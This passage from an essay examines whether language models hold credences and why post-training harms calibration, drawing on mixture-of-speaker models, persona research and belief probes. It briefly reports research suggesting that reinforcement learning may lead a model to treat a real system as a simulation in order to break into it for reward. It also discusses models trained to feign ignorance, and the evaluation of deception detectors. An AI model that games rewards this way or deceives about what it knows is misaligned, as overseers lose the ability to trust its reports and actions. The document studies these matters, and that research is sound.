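| Further training | Weights of the authors | ECE if collapse is the cause | ECE if rewards for answers are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More documents by all authors in the original proportions | Unchanged | Low | Low |
| Reward for one author's style, whatever the answer | Move to one author | Rises | Low |
| Reward for correct answers, with the authors' shares held fixed | Unchanged | Low | Rises |
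| Reward for correct answers, with no constraint on the authors | Free to move | Rises if the weights move | Rises |

The third row is the hardest to arrange, because rewarding correct answers also favours the authors who give them. Dierking and colleagues provide a method. They add a penalty that keeps the model's distribution over views close to a chosen target, and they prove that the ideal solution changes only how often each view appears. If the match is exact, the solution is

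$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_R(y)\,\frac{q(s_y)}{p_R(s_y)}$$

where $\pi_R$ is the best model without the constraint, $s_y$ is the speaker whom response $y$ expresses, $p_R$ gives the speakers' shares under $\pi_R$, and $q$ gives their target shares. This assumes that every response identifies one speaker, which the invented styles would ensure. In a first test on two pairs of values, the method moved the distribution of views on one pair closer to its target while training rewarded one side of the other.

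On the exam page, the reward raises the probability of C from 0.65 to 0.93 and the weight of the answer key from 0.7 to 0.83. Holding the weights at their original values lowers the probability of C only to 0.91. Almost all of the added confidence remains without any collapse, because the reward also changes what each speaker answers. A real model that behaved like this could become overconfident without a change of speaker.

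At every checkpoint, the researchers would need to measure three things with the same prompts:

- **The weights of the authors.** They could sample anonymous documents and use a classifier to identify the author of each from its style.
- **The model's ability to simulate each author.** They could name an author in the prompt and compare the model's answers with that author's known answers, including the mistakes.
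- **Calibration against truth.** They could compute the ECE and AUROC on new questions with lettered options, and the ECE again after fitting one temperature.

The experiment in the second row of the table needs at least two versions. In one, the favoured author's answers follow rules the model has learned, so the model can predict them with near certainty. In the other, the author answers some questions unpredictably, so the model should remain uncertain about those answers even after all the weight has moved to that author. If collapse harms calibration only when the author's answers are predictable, the ECE should rise much more in the first version.

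As a further check, the researchers could restore the speakers' original shares after the model has become overconfident, without rewarding or penalising any answer. Calibration should return if the loss of speakers caused the overconfidence, and stay poor if the training had changed each speaker's answers. Each condition would need several runs, so that differences between runs are not mistaken for effects of the training.

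Invented authors are much easier to tell apart than web page authors, so a clear result would show what can happen in a language model but not how often it happens. To apply the result to released assistants, researchers would have to repeat the measurements during ordinary post-training, where they don't know the true speakers and can only estimate each speaker's weight from samples of text.

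## Arguments about where credence resides

Even if that experiment showed that removing speakers causes overconfidence, it would leave open the philosophical question of whether anything in the base model had been 60% sure of an answer, or whether 0.6 was only a number that the network produced. One tempting argument for an answer is based on the loss of calibration itself.

### The argument from lost calibration

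1. Before post-training, a model's probabilities are calibrated.
2. These probabilities are an average over many speakers, none of whom needs to be calibrated.
3. Post-training replaces the average with a single persona, and the probabilities are no longer calibrated.
4. Calibrated probabilities are something's credences, and miscalibrated ones are not.
5. Therefore the credences belonged to the mixture, and post-training removed them.

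The conclusion depends mainly on step 4, because steps 1 to 3 are about probabilities and frequencies, not belief. But the earlier steps have problems too.

Step 1 doesn't specify what the probabilities are calibrated against. If a base model gives the goldfish myth a probability of 0.8, that is a sensible estimate of what the next author will write but a terrible estimate of whether the myth is true. The exam page shows the difference more clearly. If the answer key is reliable, C is right with probability 0.8, but the model gives C only 0.65 because a weak student may have written the page. If the page then shows B, it becomes more likely that the student wrote it, and the model gives C only 0.5 on a second question with the same figures. The probability that C is the right answer to the second question is still 0.8, because the first answer gave the model information only about the writer,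 not about the subject of the exam.

So step 1 supports credences about text, which match credences about the world only on pages like answer keys. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who talk about a model's confidence don't mean only its predictions of the next token, because they also attribute to models confidence about many other things, such as who directed a film.

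A different problem with Step 2 is that a share of votes isn't anyone's degree of belief. If 60% of voters choose one party, the 0.6 describes the electorate, and every voter may be certain. The average does behave like a belief in some ways. If each speaker's probabilities for C and not-C sum to 1, the averages do too, and when the weights follow Bayes' rule, the average changes with new evidence as a rational person's credence would. These properties therefore can't distinguish a credence from a vote share.

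Some mixtures represent uncertainty rather than the votes of a crowd. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday is more like a detective who assigns a probability of one-third to each of three suspects. But that uncertainty belongs to the detective, not to the average of the suspects. Likewise, if the weights in a mixture are credences, they belong to whatever assigns the weights.

The measurements on released models cast doubt on step 3, because they fit reward optimisation better than a collapse onto one speaker. Even if step 3 is true, training may not have destroyed the information behind the calibrated probabilities. Raising the temperature, or moving the weights part of the way back to the base model, restores much of the calibration in some models.

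However, restoring a model's calibration by fitting a temperature doesn't always recover information from the model, because researchers normally fit the temperature using known answers from outside it. Discrimination that survives tuning is better evidence that the model retained information. If a tuned model still gives more confidence to the answers it is more likely to get right, it has kept information about which questions are hard, and may have lost only the correct scale for its confidence.

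Step 4 fails because calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for credence. The forecaster who announces the base rate every day is calibrated, but she needs no opinion about any particular day. Keeling and Street quote a warning by Lin and others that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. The experts in Hora's data, on the other hand, were overconfident, and nobody concludes that they had no degrees of belief. A model that became overconfident might likewise have kept its credences, or acquired some for the first time.

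The argument therefore fails, but its conclusion could still be true, depending on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish behaviourists, for whom a credence is a number that summarises an agent's choices, from mentalists, for whom it is a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. On the behaviourist view, if someone's preferences among bets are consistent enough, a theorem gives the probabilities and values that would produce them. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who measure models' confidence must have the mentalist sense in mind, because they hope to learn how a model processes a question and seldom study its choices among bets. In that sense, a credence must belong to something whose behaviour it helps to cause. It might belong to the predictor that weighs the speakers or to the Assistant, or it might be some internal state that the output reports imperfectly.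 It may also be that nothing in the system has credences.

### The predictor that weighs the speakers

No speaker on the exam page has a confidence of 0.65. To produce that figure, a model would have to estimate who is writing and what each possible writer would answer, then update its estimate of the writer as new answers appear. If anything in a base model is uncertain, it is most plausibly whatever does this weighing. Its credences would be about the source of the text and also about the world, because facts help predict text. For example, predicting an answer key requires estimating which answer is right. Marks and colleagues similarly point out that a model can't accurately continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some method of multiplying.

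The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues holds that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training then refines its model of one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may also say that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that the training raises "the LLM's credence" that the Assistant lives in the 19th century.

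As an invented example of such a credence, suppose the model starts with a weight of 0.05 on a 19th-century speaker, and each archaic name is 20 times as probable from that speaker as from a modern one. By Bayes' rule, one archaic name raises the weight to 0.51 and a second to 0.95. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this idea, in which fine-tuning only updates the weights on speakers in response to evidence, but judge it somewhat too strong. Post-trained models also develop some new internal features, although in one study these were under 1% of the total.

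Elsewhere in the same essay, they call it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to a language model and "sensible" to attribute them to characters in its stories. The two passages are consistent if "credence" is shorthand for a weight in the mixture. A spam filter also uses Bayes' rule to weigh two hypotheses about an email, and few people would say it believes either.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator, unlike its characters, has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions". In their view, a base model has no authentic voice in which to assert anything, because whatever it writes is what some character would write.

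A related objection is that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with how a system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than truth, but humans came to track the truth in some domains because it was useful. Training a model to predict text could likewise lead it to track the truth. This reply shows only that a predictor could have beliefs.

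The weighing might also exist only in our description of the model, since the mixture formula holds whether or not the network computes anything about speakers. Andreas's classifier could read the author's type from a small network's internal state, but the network may not use that information in its predictions. It would be more informative to change the internal state and see whether the predictions change. If researchers found the state that encodes who wrote the exam page and lowered the weight on the answer key from 0.7 to 0.4, the probability of C should fall from 0.65 to 0.5. If it didn't change, that would count against the view that the network weighs speakers.

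Post-training makes it harder to say where credence resides. In many contexts, a tuned model still behaves like a predictor of documents. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format, it continued the line as part of a code notebook. But they also wrote a prompt in which a user flips a coin to choose between calculating the odds of a dice roll (heads) and writing a program to poison a city's water supply (tails). The prompt stops just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

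Across 50 versions of the prompt, which varied the tasks and swapped heads with tails, the post-trained model favored the coin-flip outcome with the more agreeable task. The base model typically gave each outcome about 50%, so post-training had made the model less calibrated on a prediction that didn't depend on factual knowledge. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that the tuned model has come to expect events to go the way the Assistant would like, which a predictor could still hold as a mistaken belief. Another is that the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes, in which case its output probabilities no longer reflect what a predictor expects.

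### The Assistant

A novelist can accurately portray an overconfident character. Likewise, if post-training makes a model simulate an overconfident Assistant, the high probabilities may be correct predictions of what that character would say. Marks and colleagues hold that the Assistant has beliefs as a character in a story does, and that knowing them helps to predict its behaviour in new situations. On this view, such post-training gives the conversation a single, overconfident believer without destroying any credences.

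To analyse false statements, Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which says that France are the champions. The model is playing a helpful, well-informed person from 2018, who would sincerely believe this. To distinguish such a mistake from an invention, they suggest generating the answer many times. If nearly all the answers agree, the character is wrong in good faith, but if they vary widely, the model is making things up.

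By this test, Qwen3-8B's confident claim that Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan would probably count as a sincere mistake. But sharpening can also make an answer stable across samples. If a base model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the answer varies from sample to sample. After sharpening by a power of 10, the probability is 0.98 and the answer hardly varies. The test would then reclassify an invention as a sincere belief, although the training had changed only the scale of the probabilities.

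The overconfidence may therefore come from the portrayal rather than the character. Marks and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or the mistake may reflect the author's own ignorance. A tuned model's extreme probabilities could likewise reflect the Assistant's self-assurance or a side effect of training the network that simulates it.

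Readers judge a character's confidence from its words and actions, without seeing how probable each word was. Similarly, if the Assistant has a credence, its statements about its own confidence and its willingness to check an answer are better evidence of that credence than the probability of an answer letter such as C. Someone who locates credence in the Assistant can accept this and point out that its stated percentages are also too high. Those percentages rise when an answer appears in the assistant's message instead of the user's, as one might expect from a character attached to its own opinions.

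A harder question is whether there is one Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations while it answered questions in each role. The roles differed most along a dimension running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was very close to the professional end of this dimension but well inside the range on the other main dimensions.

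When Lu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of one model, the dimensions were nearly identical. They conclude that the Assistant is a combination of character types that the base model already represents, and that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings tended to pull the models away from the Assistant.

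*RL creates split personas* goes further and argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model different personas for different contexts, each with the beliefs that earn the most reward there. When asked, a model might correctly say that a system looks like the real internet, but treat it as a simulation during a task that rewards breaking into it. The author calls this account far from proven. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that even within one conversation, a chat program plays a set of characters that fit what it has written so far. If that is right, the Assistant is a small mixture of characters, and its 90% could again be a vote share among them.

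People's confidence also varies with their company and mood, so some variation doesn't disqualify the Assistant from having credences. It needs to be stable enough for its beliefs to predict what it does. Overconfidence that doesn't depend on the character would be more damaging. Suppose researchers asked a tuned model, in the same chat format, to answer as a student who guesses every letter at random. The model should give each of four options a probability of about 0.25. If it understood the role but still gave one letter 0.99 on every question, the extra confidence would not be a trait of the Assistant.

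Even a stable Assistant might not have the credences that the network's information would support. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the network still contains the information.

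### Internal states that the output reports imperfectly

The information in the network might itself amount to credence, with the output probabilities as an unreliable report of it. One reason to distrust the output is that its probabilities belong to words, whereas credences belong to claims. Suppose a model answers the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" with "Yes" at a probability of 0.50, "Absolutely" at 0.10, "No" at 0.20, "Probably" at 0.15 and irrelevant words at 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such figures into a credence:

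| Rule | Credence that Canberra is the capital |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Add up all the affirmative words | 0.60 |
| Divide the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together | 0.75 |

They reject all three methods. Taking only "Yes" ignores its synonyms. Adding up the affirmative words gives totals for yes and no that sum to 0.80 instead of 1. Dividing by 0.80 fixes that but discards "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of writing "Probably" with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Rewording the question can also change the figures without changing the claim.

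Temperature is another problem because users choose it, but a credence should depend on the model. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, which is usually 1. At that temperature, a sharpened model gives overconfident probabilities, while a temperature of 2.5 might give calibrated ones. If the credence is an internal state, both sets of probabilities are readings of it on different scales, and we don't have to call either one the model's real confidence.

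Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for beliefs inside the network. The usual tool is a probe, a separate small model that researchers train to tell from the network's internal state whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards that such a state should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It should be right about settled questions on which the model ought to know the answer.
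- **Coherence.** High confidence in a sentence should go with low confidence in its negation, and rewording should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Calibration appears only in a footnote, as a possible extra test on claims a model couldn't know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. In the argument from lost calibration, by contrast, calibration was the mark of credence.

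The evidence on these standards is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were right about more than 80% of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The direction in a network's activations that separates true from false can also differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

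A probe can also detect the wrong property. On settled facts, the true sentences are nearly the same as the sentences most Westerners believe, so a probe trained on them might detect popularity instead of truth. Popular myths can help distinguish the two because they are widely believed but false. If a probe classified the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory as true, it would probably be tracking what people say, as a model calibrated against text would.

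Showing that a model uses an internal state requires changing that state. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who shifted a model's activations from the "true" side to the "false" side and checked whether the model got worse at judging statements true or false. If it consistently does, the model was relying on that state.

Keeling and Street still don't accept that a model has credences just because its internal states carry information about truth. A probe could predict truth better than chance from the strength of a model's desires, if the model tended to desire what is true. An internal feature that separates true statements from false ones also need not be a degree of confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that current models meet their standards. In response to doubts about coherence, they say that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either,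 and they expect better methods to reveal more uniformity if it is there.

The classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on a tuned Mistral-7B shows that information about correctness can survive post-training, but it doesn't show that this information is calibrated. A more direct test would take a probe that is calibrated on the base model and apply it to the tuned model without refitting, because refitting it to the right answers could add calibration that the tuned model lacks. The test seems feasible, since Marks and colleagues report that internal features found in base models typically carry over to their post-trained versions.

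If the probe's readings stayed calibrated while the output became overconfident, and altering the state changed the answers, the credence would plausibly still be there but be reported inaccurately. If the readings became as overconfident as the output, or altering the state had no effect, this view would be much less convincing. If the probe stopped working, the result would be hard to interpret, because training might have moved the information without removing it.

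### Nothing in the system

The training objectives can explain why base models are calibrated and why that calibration is later lost, without referring to belief. Adding that the network used to be 60% sure of C and is now 90% sure doesn't improve the explanation.

Keeling and Street take seriously the possibility that language models have no credences, in which case every literal attribution of credence to them is false. They consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's reports about itself are weak evidence because it has learned to imitate how people talk. Its abilities are better evidence, but they may have other explanations. For example, a model that can describe a simulated room after moving through it might have degrees of belief about the room's layout, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language.

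The standard methods of eliciting an honest credence don't work on a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein describe one such method, a payment based on the Brier score. Someone who announces a credence of $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. A person who is 60% sure expects 76 cents from announcing 0.6 and only 60 cents from announcing 1, so they have a reason to announce their real credence. A language model can't receive the money, and there is no reason to think it would want it.

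Whether these considerations rule out credence depends on what a belief is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a pragmatic test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. The test doesn't require finding a hidden mental state. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) likewise argues that language agents can have beliefs under a wide range of theories. Language agents are systems built around a language model that record, in English sentences, what they take to be true and what they want. A bare model answering an exam question keeps no such record, so the argument is less persuasive in that case.

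A sceptic can accept the pragmatic test but deny that a bare model passes it. To predict how often a model writes C, we only need its probability for C, so attributing a belief to it adds nothing. Attributing a belief becomes useful when one credence predicts many kinds of behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives a reason to doubt that this holds for models, since their apparent beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. It is also hard to tell whether a new prompt has changed what a model believes or only started a new role-play.

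The sceptic would have trouble explaining a single internal quantity that controlled many behaviours the way a belief does. Suppose researchers found such a quantity for the claim that C is right and lowered it from 0.9 to 0.6. The model should then state a lower percentage, check the answer more often when checking takes little effort, and rely less on C in later reasoning, however the researchers word the question. The change should also affect dishonest characters. A model playing a liar needs an estimate of the truth to avoid it, so lowering the quantity should make the liar less sure that C is the answer to hide.
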